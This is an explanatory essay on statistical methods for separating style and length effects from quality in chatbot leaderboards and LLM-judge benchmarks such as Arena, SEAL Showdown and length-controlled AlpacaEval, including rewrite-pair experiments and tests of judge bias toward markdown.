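Arena publishes scores with and without style control, but the difference between a model's two scores is an unreliable measure of style's contribution because the scores come from a logistic regression. In a logistic regression, adding any term that helps predict the votes tends to increase the other coefficients, even if the term has nothing to do with the models' average style. In an ordinary linear regression, the difference would be close to right.

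Suppose two models, A and B, write equally long answers on average, but A's answer is longer on half of the prompts and B's is longer on the other half. Suppose also that A is 1 unit stronger at equal length and that the longer answer gains 2 units of strength, which is far more than in Arena's data but makes the effect easy to see.

When A's answer is longer, its advantage is 1 + 2 = 3 and it wins 95% of the time. When B's answer is longer, A's advantage is 1 − 2 = −1 and A wins 27% of the time. Overall, A wins 61% of the votes. A regression without the length term is fitted only to this overall rate and estimates A's lead as 0.45. Adding the length term recovers the correct lead of 1.

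The models have the same average style, so style contributes nothing to the gap between them. With the shortcut, style would wrongly appear to lower A's score by 0.55 units, or about 95 points. The plain regression gives A a smaller lead because it treats the effect of length as random noise, and more noise pushes every win rate toward 50%.

With Arena's actual length coefficient, 0.249 instead of 2, the distortion is small. A wins 77.7% and 67.9% of the time in the two halves, and the plain regression estimates the lead as 0.986. On the leaderboard, a 174-point lead would appear as 171 points. The distortion is roughly proportional to the gap, so it barely affects two models that are 7 points apart. The distortion would matter more if analysts added a much stronger predictor, such as a measure of whether each answer was correct.

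Subtraction has a second problem because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Operators fix one model's score and measure the others against it. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, for instance, holds Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 in its charts of scores over time. If both versions of a leaderboard fix the same model at the same score, subtraction gives that model a style contribution of zero, however it writes, and shifts all the other models' contributions by the same amount. Comparing gaps between models removes this problem but not the rescaling. It is safer to multiply the style coefficients from a single controlled regression by each model's average style.

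### Adding tone and emojis

By early 2025, models on Arena had become chattier. In April, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis to the regression, along with five categories of tone from "very negative" to "very positive". A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, assigned the tone. It was instructed to classify only the chatbot's style of expression, ignoring the user's messages and the positivity of the subject matter.

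The four original coefficients changed little from 2024. Length still had by far the largest, at 0.238, followed by headers at 0.029, lists at 0.020 and bold at 0.014. Emojis had almost no effect (−0.004). The tone coefficients were 0.029 for very positive, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral, −0.043 for negative and close to zero for very negative. When the team removed length and markdown from the regression, the very positive coefficient rose to 0.042, which suggests that enthusiastic answers also tend to be long or heavily formatted.

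The regression coefficients, which adjust for which models wrote the answers and how long the answers were, imply a much smaller preference for very positive answers than the post's raw win rates do. Without those adjustments, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which would be worth 98 points if the models were otherwise equal.

Oddly, the comparison also found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants hostility. Tone is part of the task in those cases, so a polite reply fails it.

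The examples in the post show how hard it is to measure tone separately from content. In the "very negative" example, the user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The model correctly replies that this never happened and calls the question nonsense. The "negative" example is a riddle about Sally, whose three brothers each have two sisters. The model's answer includes a complaint that the user didn't need to mention Sally's sex, and it wrongly gives her seven sisters instead of one. If the classifier labels flat corrections as negative, the tone variable partly measures whether a model contradicts its users. Some of the low win rate for negative answers may also come from mistakes like the one about Sally.

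With all these controls in place, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which writes more plainly, rose. These shifts can't be attributed to the tone controls alone, because the regression also controlled for length and markdown, and length has by far the largest coefficient.

### The Llama 4 submission

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a high Arena ranking for Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models. The ranking was for Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a different version from the one people could download. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), LMArena called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's head-to-head results, added the downloadable version to the site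 and updated its policies.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena's practices, reports that Meta also tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. A developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score has an advantage, since one variant will probably get a lucky run of votes. In its reply, Arena estimated this advantage at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and said it fades to zero as new votes arrive.

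That estimate covers luck, but the variants may also differ in style. If one is friendlier and uses more bullet points, and voters like this, the developer will tend to pick it. New votes won't remove the advantage because the voters' preference is real. In its reply, Arena argues that any substantial gain has to come from substantial improvements to the model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best version. Someone who uses the leaderboard to find an enjoyable chatbot can accept this, but the defense is weaker for someone who reads the score as a measure of reasoning or knowledge.

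Style control only partly protects against such tuning. It removes the average benefit of the features in the regression, but if the tuning also taught the model to tell better jokes or flatter the user, that benefit remains in the model's controlled strength. The experimental model's fall under style and sentiment control also doesn't show how much the customization had helped it. Measuring that would require a comparison with the downloadable version, and the gap between the two could still reflect changes in content as well as style.

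Arena's rules now address this kind of substitution. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer who wants a score listed during an early release on the site to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release publicly. If the public model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

### Another leaderboard, with loading time as style

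Scale AI, a company that provides data and evaluations to AI developers, launched a similar leaderboard called SEAL Showdown in September 2025. People talk to a model of their choice in Scale's chat app, which sometimes shows a second, anonymous answer next to the one from their current model. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a Bradley–Terry regression with three style features: the differences in token count, number of markdown elements, and loading time. A separate term accounts for any advantage the current model has from already being in the conversation.

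Length was strongly associated with winning. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Voters could also choose "both good" or "both bad", and these ties account for the other 13% if it makes no difference which side an answer appears on. Counting each tie as half a win gives the longer answer a win rate of 73.5%, equivalent to a lead of about 177 points.

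This is four times the 43 points from Arena's regression, but the two figures measure different things. A difference of 2,000 tokens is very large for a chat answer, so it may equal several of Arena's units. Scale's percentages also don't adjust for which models wrote the answers. If strong models tend to write longer answers, the 67% partly reflects their higher quality. Scale reports how the controls changed ranks and scores but doesn't list the coefficients, so a closer comparison isn't possible.

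| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost first place to GPT-5 Chat and fell to fourth when Scale applied all three controls. Length was the main cause, since the two Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the leaderboard.

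o3 rose from ninth to fifth under the markdown control because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text through the interface that Scale used, and Scale showed it to voters without asking the models for markdown. Some of their deficit without the control therefore came from how Scale ran them. That part is weak evidence of the models' abilities, since a developer could have fixed it with one line of instructions.

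Scale's voters also preferred answers that took longer to load. The report suggests that people may see a long wait as a sign of careful thought, or that there may be some other cause the regression misses. Loading time isn't a property of the text, so it isn't usually considered part of response style. Some models are slow because they reason at length before answering, which can improve the answer. The "Thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 does this, and controlling for loading time alone moved it from second to seventh.

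Scale found that the thinking versions of the Claude models did better than their ordinary versions on difficult prompts, although such prompts were too rare to affect the ranking much. On those prompts, at least, slower answers seem more likely to be good, so a regression that treats delay as style may subtract some of the quality that the extra reasoning produced. The same objection applies to controlling for length. Scale's combined ranking estimates something narrower than its description suggests, namely which model voters would prefer if all the models responded at the same speed and with the same length and formatting.

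### What Arena controls for in late 2026

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, according to the announcement of its public dataset of past leaderboards. The default text ranking is almost certainly the style-controlled one. LMArena moved its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model on the grounds that style works differently in search than in chat, which would make little sense if chat already used the ordinary model. In a 2026 discussion of the public dataset, *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that a model in the website's top ten was missing from the data, and an Arena employee then updated the data. Both apparently took the website's text ranking to be the style-controlled one.

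It is less clear which features the default includes. In April 2025, LMArena said it would soon add sentiment control to all categories. But when it released 140,000 votes that July, it described the style control data as token and markdown counts and did not mention emojis or tone. The changelog that LMArena, now called Arena, started that month records no change to the style features up to October 26, 2026. The best guess is therefore that the default still uses the four features from 2024. The two corrections from May 2026 add terms to the same regression, but neither concerns style.

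The most recent coefficients LMArena has published as numbers seem to be from April 2025. Its July 2025 analysis plots them over time and describes them as "fairly stable", but that was more than a year and several generations of models ago. Anyone can calculate a newer set from the 140,000 votes using LMArena's ranking code, which was released with an example that reproduces the style-controlled leaderboard. Liu (2026) analyzed the same votes with eleven text features of his own and found that word count was the strongest predictor, as in LMArena's two published regressions. But these votes end in July 2025, so they can't show whether people still respond to length in the same way.

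Old or slightly wrong coefficients would matter most at the top of the table. Suppose the true length coefficient is now 0.20 but the regression still uses 0.25. A model whose answers average one unit longer than its rivals' would then lose about 9 points too many, which is more than the 7-point gap between the top two text models in November 2026. Arena can avoid this error by refitting the coefficients as votes come in, which a joint regression does automatically. If the coefficient is wrong because longer answers also contain more useful content, refitting doesn't help, as new votes will have the same problem.

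## Length-adjusted win rates and the risk of removing real quality

Arena's style control builds on a method that *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) introduced four months earlier to correct the scores of LLM judges. The method uses a regression to remove the advantage that long answers have on AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark with 805 prompts. The tested model and a fixed baseline model both answer every prompt, and an LLM judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. In AlpacaEval 2, a version of GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge.

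AlpacaEval's developers originally chose not to adjust scores for length, because human annotators preferred long answers too. But once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, model developers could raise a model's score a lot just by making its answers wordier.

### The equal-length question

The adjusted score is meant to answer a hypothetical question: what would the win rate be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's? The regression behind it has three terms:

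P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. The instruction term allows for prompts that suit the baseline unusually well or badly, such as coding tasks if the baseline is a strong programmer. The length term is

coefficient × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of length differences)

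where tanh is an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A length difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three become 0.995. Making a long answer even longer therefore has almost no further effect on the predicted result.

To get the adjusted win rate, the program fits all three terms, sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over the prompts. Suppose a model's own term is −0.4, its length coefficient is 0.6, and its answer to an average prompt is two standard deviations longer than the baseline's. Its predicted chance of winning is sigmoid(−0.4 + 0.6 × 0.96), or 54%. Without the length term, it is sigmoid(−0.4), or 40%.

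All models on Arena share one length coefficient, but AlpacaEval fits a separate one for each model so that adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the older scores. But a model whose longer answers win because they contain more useful material will then get a large coefficient, and the adjustment will lower its score more than that of a model whose extra words make no difference to the judge.

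### Telling models to be brief or wordy

To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues told the same models to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information and, in a separate run, to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, verbose | Adjusted, concise | Adjusted, verbose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
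| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate nearly tripled when it was prompted to be verbose instead of concise. Adjusting for length reduced the gap between its highest and lowest win rates from 41 percentage points to 10. Across models, the normalized standard deviation of win rates over the concise, standard and verbose prompts fell from 25% to 10%.

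The adjustment worked much better for some models than for others. It made Mixtral's scores almost constant, but Claude 2.1's score still moved by 12 points, compared with 15 before. The verbose instruction multiplied Claude's odds of winning by 3.2 before the adjustment and by 2.0 after it.

A developer can still exploit the length bias that remains after adjustment. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey length limits, and changing the requested length moved the model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

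Claude's score might change even with a perfect adjustment. If Claude drops a useful caveat when told to be brief, its answer is worse and should score lower. The test counts any such change as a flaw in the metric, so it can't distinguish leftover length bias from a real difference in quality.

### What became of AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval 2 is now mostly of historical interest. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the official leaderboard was last updated on December 27, 2024. Its highest adjusted win rate, 86.46%, belongs to an adversarial "null model" that gives every prompt the same reply, so length control offers little protection against attacks that don't rely on length.

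The original judge is also no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists two shutdown dates for that version of GPT-4 Turbo, March 26 and October 23, 2026, and both have passed. AlpacaEval's maintainers added GPT-4.1 as an alternative judge in August 2025, but scores from a different judge aren't comparable with the published ones, and OpenAI plans to shut GPT-4.1 down on January 14, 2027. EvalScope, another evaluation toolkit, has its own version of the benchmark, but its *alpaca eval* page still lists the retired GPT-4 Turbo as the default judge and offers only the raw win rate.

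The regression method is still in use, although the leaderboard has ended. Arena-Hard-v2, a newer benchmark with an LLM judge, has an optional length feature in its Bradley–Terry regression. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used this feature to check a training method meant to control answer length. On hard prompts, the method's score fell from 20.40 to 17.30 with the length feature on, but it still beat the two rival length-control methods, which scored 14.07 and 16.93.

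### Why longer answers win

The main objection to these adjustments is that length may be connected to votes in several ways, and only some of them are unfair.

The judge may favor longer answers only because they tend to be better. A model that knows a topic well tends to write both a better answer and a longer one.

Longer responses may also win votes without being better. Training can make a model wordy, and the judge can mistake the extra words for thoroughness.

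Finally, longer answers may win votes because they contain needed information. If a more capable model includes a warning or a step that a weaker model leaves out, its answer will be longer, and the judge is right to prefer it for being more complete.

Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects length, length affects the judge's vote, and this influence should not count. Their adjusted win rate estimates a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of switching models while length stays fixed. This is the right quantity if judges reward padding, but it leaves out part of the better model's real advantage if the extra words carry needed information.

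Suppose two models, A and B, answer 100 tutoring questions. Each answer contains two or three correct steps of 50 words each. The judge ignores length. It prefers a three-step answer to a two-step answer 80% of the time and otherwise has no preference. Only A includes the third step on 64 questions, only B does on 4, and both or neither do on the other 32.

| | Questions | A's win rate | A's expected wins |
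| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A is 50 words longer | 64 | 80% | 51.2 |
| Equal length | 32 | 50% | 16.0 |
| B is 50 words longer | 4 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Total | 100 | 68% | 68.0 |

Length fully explains this pattern. A wins half the time when the answers are equally long, so the regression gives A an adjusted win rate of 50%. The adjustment removes 18 percentage points, all of which A earned by including a correct step more often.

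If the third step were filler and the judge favored filler, the lengths and votes would be the same, and removing the 18 points would be correct. We couldn't tell which is the case by collecting more votes of this kind. Li and colleagues planned randomized trials to measure how length itself affects Arena's voters.

### When equal length means unequal luck

Even if adjusting for length removes no credit that a model earned, it can still distort the comparison between models. This can happen when something unmeasured affects both length and votes, because length also depends partly on which model wrote the answer.

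Suppose models A and B each know half of all topics well. The judge scores answers only on that knowledge, so the models should get equal scores. Both models write 100 more words when they know a topic well, and A also habitually writes 100 words more than B.

| | Topic known badly | Topic known well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 200 words | 300 words |
| Model B | 100 words | 200 words |

Only the 200-word answers can be compared at equal length, and these come from A's weak topics and B's strong ones. B will win nearly all of these comparisons, so the regression will rate B as the stronger model and lower A's score for a habit that never won it any votes.

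Statisticians call this collider bias, because two causes (habit and knowledge) both affect the variable the analyst holds fixed. AlpacaEval's instruction term helps if some prompts are harder for models in general, but it doesn't account for one model knowing about tax law and another about gardening. To remove this bias, an analyst would need a measure of what each model knows about each topic, or an experiment that changes only length.

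### Safeguards in the regression

Dubois and colleagues use weak regularization, which penalizes large length coefficients. If either the model term or the length term could explain a model's poor results, the penalty favors the model term.

Dubois and colleagues added the penalty to the regression to prevent a form of cheating. A developer could cut nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only the very good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. Without the penalty, the regression would attribute the many losses to shortness and predict excellent results at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted win rate without the penalty was 25.9%. The penalty lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

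Other adjustments the team tried had different weaknesses. One averages two win rates, the first from prompts where the model wrote more than the baseline and the second from prompts where it wrote less. With this method, the truncated answers gained 40.8 points. Another divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference, which limited the gain to 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the chosen method. But it was more sensitive to instructions about length, and its result can't be clearly interpreted as a win rate.

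The penalty does little to keep the adjustment from removing earned credit. In the tutoring example, length fits the votes perfectly, so a weak penalty would restore only a small part of A's 18 points. A strong penalty would restore more, but it would also keep more of the reward for padding.

The regression also needs both long and short answers from each model. If a model's answers are always far longer than the baseline's, the tanh term is close to 1 on every prompt, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from the model's ability. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, so some adjusted win rates may be poor estimates.

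This may explain a strange result that Hu, Song and colleagues report in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024). They had GPT-4 Turbo write answers in several length ranges and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. Answers averaging 708 words had a raw win rate of 71.2% and an adjusted rate of 54.3%. For answers averaging 913 words, the raw rate was 67.0% and the adjusted rate was 36.2%. The longest answers may well have been worse, but the 18-point drop in the adjusted rate looks more like unreliable extrapolation than a measurement of quality.

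### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

The main evidence that the adjustment improves AlpacaEval is that it brings the rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's, which are based on human votes. Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for the increase was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

But the Arena ranks did not yet control for style, and Arena's voters also preferred longer answers. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may focus on surface features. So a benchmark could agree with Arena partly because it rewards the same style.

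Adjusting AlpacaEval's scores for length increased their agreement with Arena. This increase is harder to dismiss if Arena's voters like long answers, because that preference would favor the raw scores, which also reward length. The increase suggests that raw AlpacaEval rewarded length more than the voters did.

But the right amount of credit for length may not be zero. Suppose that ability and length are independent and vary equally across models, and that AlpacaEval's raw score adds 1 point per unit of length to a model's ability, while Arena's voters add 0.25.

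| Points per unit of length in the benchmark | Correlation with Arena |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (raw) | 0.86 |
| 0.25 (same as Arena) | 1.00 |
| 0 (full adjustment) | 0.97 |
| −0.2 (too much adjustment) | 0.90 |

Fully length-adjusted scores correlate better with human votes than raw scores do, but so do scores that penalize length unfairly. The correlation is highest when the adjusted scores reflect the voters' own length preference, whether or not that preference is justified. A higher correlation therefore can't show that an adjustment removed only undeserved credit.

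The correlation was also lower among stronger models. LMSYS (2024) compared 20 top models in April and found a rank correlation with Arena of 0.908 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.913 for MT-Bench. On a measure that accounts for statistical uncertainty, agreement with Arena was 81% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 26% for MT-Bench. LMSYS doesn't give figures for raw AlpacaEval, so the comparison can't show whether length control helped among these models.

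An obvious next test would be to compare length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores with Arena's style-controlled ranks, but nobody seems to have published that comparison. Even a high correlation would be hard to interpret, because both regressions could remove credit for the same real differences in quality.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues tested this more directly. They replaced AlpacaEval's fixed baseline answers with GPT-4 answers whose length fell in the same 200-word range as the tested answer, a method they call AdapAlpaca. They also had 25 people who work with language models judge the tested answers against both the fixed and the length-matched baselines. GPT-4 wrote the tested answers under three different instructions: to be concise, to be detailed, or to be detailed, relevant and logical ("quality enhancement").

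| Instruction | Judge, raw | Judge, length-adjusted | People, original baseline | People, similar length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Quality enhancement | 70.2% | 49.4% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that length-controlled win rates are unreliable because the raw rates are closer to people's votes against the original baseline than the adjusted rates are. This isn't a fair test of the adjustment, because people were judging answers of different lengths, while the adjusted rate is supposed to predict the result at equal length.

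The last column is a better standard, and the adjusted rates are closer to it than the raw rates are for all three instructions. The adjustment still goes too far each time. Quality-enhanced answers won 58.9% of the human comparisons at similar length, but the regression reduced their win rate to 49.4%, removing an advantage that extra length alone doesn't explain.

The same thing happened with answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. In all nine comparisons, the regression overcorrected relative to the human result at similar length, making adjusted win rates too high for concise answers and too low for the longer ones. The largest errors were for concise answers from Llama and Qwen, which won 7% and 9% of the human comparisons but had adjusted win rates of 26% and 31%.

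The matching may cause some of the overshoot, because two answers in the same 200-word range can still differ greatly in length, which matters most for concise answers. A GPT-4 answer written to a word limit may also be better or worse than the ordinary baseline answer. But nine errors in the same direction are reasonably good evidence that AlpacaEval's regression over-adjusts when an instruction changes a model's usual length. They are weaker evidence about models answering normally.

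### Separating length from information

Matching lengths doesn't show whether the extra words in a longer answer were useful. Hu and colleagues try to address this by splitting quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which they estimate with conditional entropy, a measure of how much information a text contains given the prompt. When they pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, tripling its length without adding information, it lost to the original more often than it won. Added length evidently doesn't always improve the judge's verdict, although such blatant repetition is much easier to spot than ordinary padding.

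A more informative answer can also be the wrong one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines models that judge answers to questions about images, and measures their preference for informative answers separately from their preference for long ones. In one dataset, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of cases, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong in half of the cases, accuracy fell to just above chance. Crediting a model for all the information in its answers would reward it for detailed descriptions of things that aren't in the picture.

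Analysts can also use human ratings to separate length bias from real quality. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* demonstrates this with simulated scores for requests written by language learners, where polite phrases add words and make a request more appropriate. Length had a correlation of 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the LLM scores. The tutorial subtracts the human score from the LLM score and tests whether the difference grows with length. The difference grew by 0.23 points for every 9.5 additional words, and the tutorial counts only this excess as bias, rather than the whole effect of length.

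This method inherits any bias in the human ratings. According to a copy of AlpacaEval's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, human annotators chose the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths clearly differed, and the original GPT-4 judge did so 68% of the time. If these annotators were the standard, almost all of the judge's preference for length would count as legitimate. But crowd workers often favor style over factual accuracy, according to the same documentation.

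A second measure that is less sensitive to length can help without relying on human ratings. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), researchers disabled a pattern associated with empathy in a Gemma model's internal activity. An LLM judge then gave the model lower scores for cognitive empathy (understanding another person's point of view). Most of this drop disappeared after the researchers controlled for length and prompt, so the intervention may have mainly changed how much the model wrote.

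A classifier that reads only the first 64 tokens of each response also showed a drop in empathy, and adjusting for length barely changed it (from 0.199 to 0.193 points). The researchers therefore base their conclusion on the classifier and treat the larger drop in the judge's scores as partly an effect of length. If they had relied only on the judge's adjusted score, they could easily have missed a real loss of empathy.

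## Rewriting responses so that only style changes

A regression on existing votes can't show whether a longer answer won because it was longer or because it said more. An experimenter can test this by rewriting an answer in a different style while keeping its claims the same, then having the same evaluator score both versions. The two versions form a rewrite pair, and the average score difference across pairs is the style effect. It is hard to make sure that only the style has changed.

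### How to run the experiment

Suppose a benchmark's operator wants to know how much an LLM judge rewards markdown. The experiment has six steps:

1. Choose the style change and write an instruction for it, such as "Add headers, bold type and bullet points, but change nothing else."
2. Have a language model apply the instruction to a sample of real answers.
3. Check that each rewrite makes the same claims as its original, and discard the ones that don't.
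4. Put the two versions of each answer in random order, or show the judge both orders.
5. Have the judge score both versions or choose between them.
6. Average the differences over all pairs.

Some style instructions are hard to follow without changing the content. A model can add bullet points without adding facts, but to make an answer longer it has to write more sentences, which may repeat earlier points or add a useful example. Experiments on length therefore need a stricter content check than experiments on markdown.

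Researchers use language models, people or both to check that the rewrites keep the original content. Kunievsky and Pertusi had GPT-4o rewrite student essays in several styles and then compare each rewrite with its original. It rejected between 0.2% and 4.0% of the rewrites, depending on the style. Because GPT-4o was checking its own rewrites, it may have overlooked its typical mistakes.

Two people checked 320 of Ji and colleagues' rewritten research ideas and found that 93.1% had kept their scientific substance. In a breakdown by style, which lists 240 pairs, the rate was 97.5% for plain paraphrases and 87.5% for the most heavily hyped versions, so the strongest style changes also changed the content most often. If one rewrite in eight loses something important and the judge takes off 2 points each time, the average score difference shifts by 0.25 points, which could easily hide a real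 preference for the style.

Some judges favor whichever answer they see first. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, originally put the markdown version first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have appeared to prefer markdown. Soumik later added a reversed copy of each pair. Averaging over both orders cancels a constant preference for one position.

### Comparing a rewrite with a second rewrite

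Language models tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite. If a model turns a carelessly typed answer into markdown and also fixes the spelling, the judge's score reflects both changes. A content check won't catch this, because the claims are still the same.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewriting twice. The model turns the plain answer into markdown, then turns that version back into plain text. The experimenter compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. The model has rewritten both, so both should have clean spelling, and the remaining difference should come from the markdown.

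To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed a feature that shouldn't affect scores at all. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, and scored the reviews with a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. They then added typos only to the reviews that did start with a vowel. One review went through these versions:

| Version | Opening words | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of" | −7.6 |
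| First rewrite | "Great to see some of" | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | "It was great to see some of" | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Over the whole set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

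The proof that this works relies on two assumptions. First, the accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the model has to fix typos as often when it removes markdown as when it adds it. Second, the effect of these changes on the score must not depend on the style. A reward model that lowered the score more for typos in formal text than in casual text would violate the second assumption.

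Length is a difficult case for the first assumption. A model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens it again. Those facts then appear in only one of the two rewrites, and their value counts as an effect of length.

One of Reber and colleagues' examples is a hastily typed list of the advantages of solid-state drives. The original scored 0.134, a longer rewrite 0.174, and a shortened version of that rewrite 0.163. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 points when the longer rewrite is compared with the original, but only 0.010 when it is compared with the shortened version, so about three-quarters of the apparent reward came from something the two rewrites share. That probably includes better punctuation, but it may also include information, because the shortened version still explains that the drives suit compact devices, whereas the original only says that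 smaller ones are available. Using a second rewrite can therefore remove too much from the estimate as well as too little.

For several leading reward models, the double-rewrite estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than the difference in score between ordinary long and short responses. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artifact of comparing ordinary responses. This is plausible, since longer responses differ from shorter ones in many other ways. However, the estimate also depends on how much length the rewriting model added, so it could be small partly because the rewrites were only slightly longer.

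The average effect can also hide a difference between the effects of adding a style and removing it. Removing headers from an answer organized around them may hurt more than adding headers to a short paragraph helps. Reber and colleagues therefore report separate estimates for responses that already have the feature and responses that don't. If nearly all the models on a leaderboard use markdown, the effect of removing it is more relevant.

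Researchers still need to read the rewrites. When a response was itself a question, the rewriting model sometimes answered it instead of rewriting it. When asked for a negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, the model produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". The method is cheap, though. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

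### Markdown and length in five judges

Soumik used Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce a markdown version and a plain version of the answers to 50 questions, so that the right verdict on each pair would be a tie. Five LLM judges could pick either version or declare a tie. The style score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so it runs from −1 (always prose) to 1 (always markdown).

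Another 50 pairs each matched a short answer with an expanded version that was supposed to add no facts. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length and asked the judges to compare them with the originals, to check whether the judges could recognize when extra length was useful.

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Chose complete over cut version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
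| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, but the five differed on length. Claude and GPT-4o usually recognized a more complete answer without favoring padding, whereas the other three favored both more complete answers and padded ones. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current judges may behave differently.

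The length results come from Soumik's revised analysis. The paper still lists among its summary claims that all the judges prefer concise answers, which contradicts the revised figures. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer had come out shorter than the original, and the revision corrects for this by checking which answer was longer. But in those 16 pairs, the longer answer still isn't the one that was meant to contain padding.

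Fifty pairs is also a small sample. The 95% margin of error on a score near zero would be about 0.28 if a judge never declared a tie, and smaller if it did. Claude's −0.12 is therefore consistent with no preference about length, and the gap between Llama's +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's +0.40 is too small to distinguish from chance.

#### Do people share the preference?

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a judge that favors it isn't necessarily biased. To see whether people would choose the same versions, Soumik and one volunteer each judged 30 of the markdown pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, the rate was 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% for Claude, 73% for Llama and 53% for GPT-4o.

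These percentages understate the difference for Llama. The two people never declared a tie, but Llama did in about a quarter of the pairs, and it chose plain prose in only 3%. When it picked a winner, it picked markdown 96% of the time. With ties excluded, GPT-4o picked markdown 57% of the time, the same rate as the two people.

The comparison makes it unlikely that the strong preferences of the other four judges simply match those of these two readers, but it provides very little evidence about people in general, and Arena's voters could be quite different. One reader chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance.

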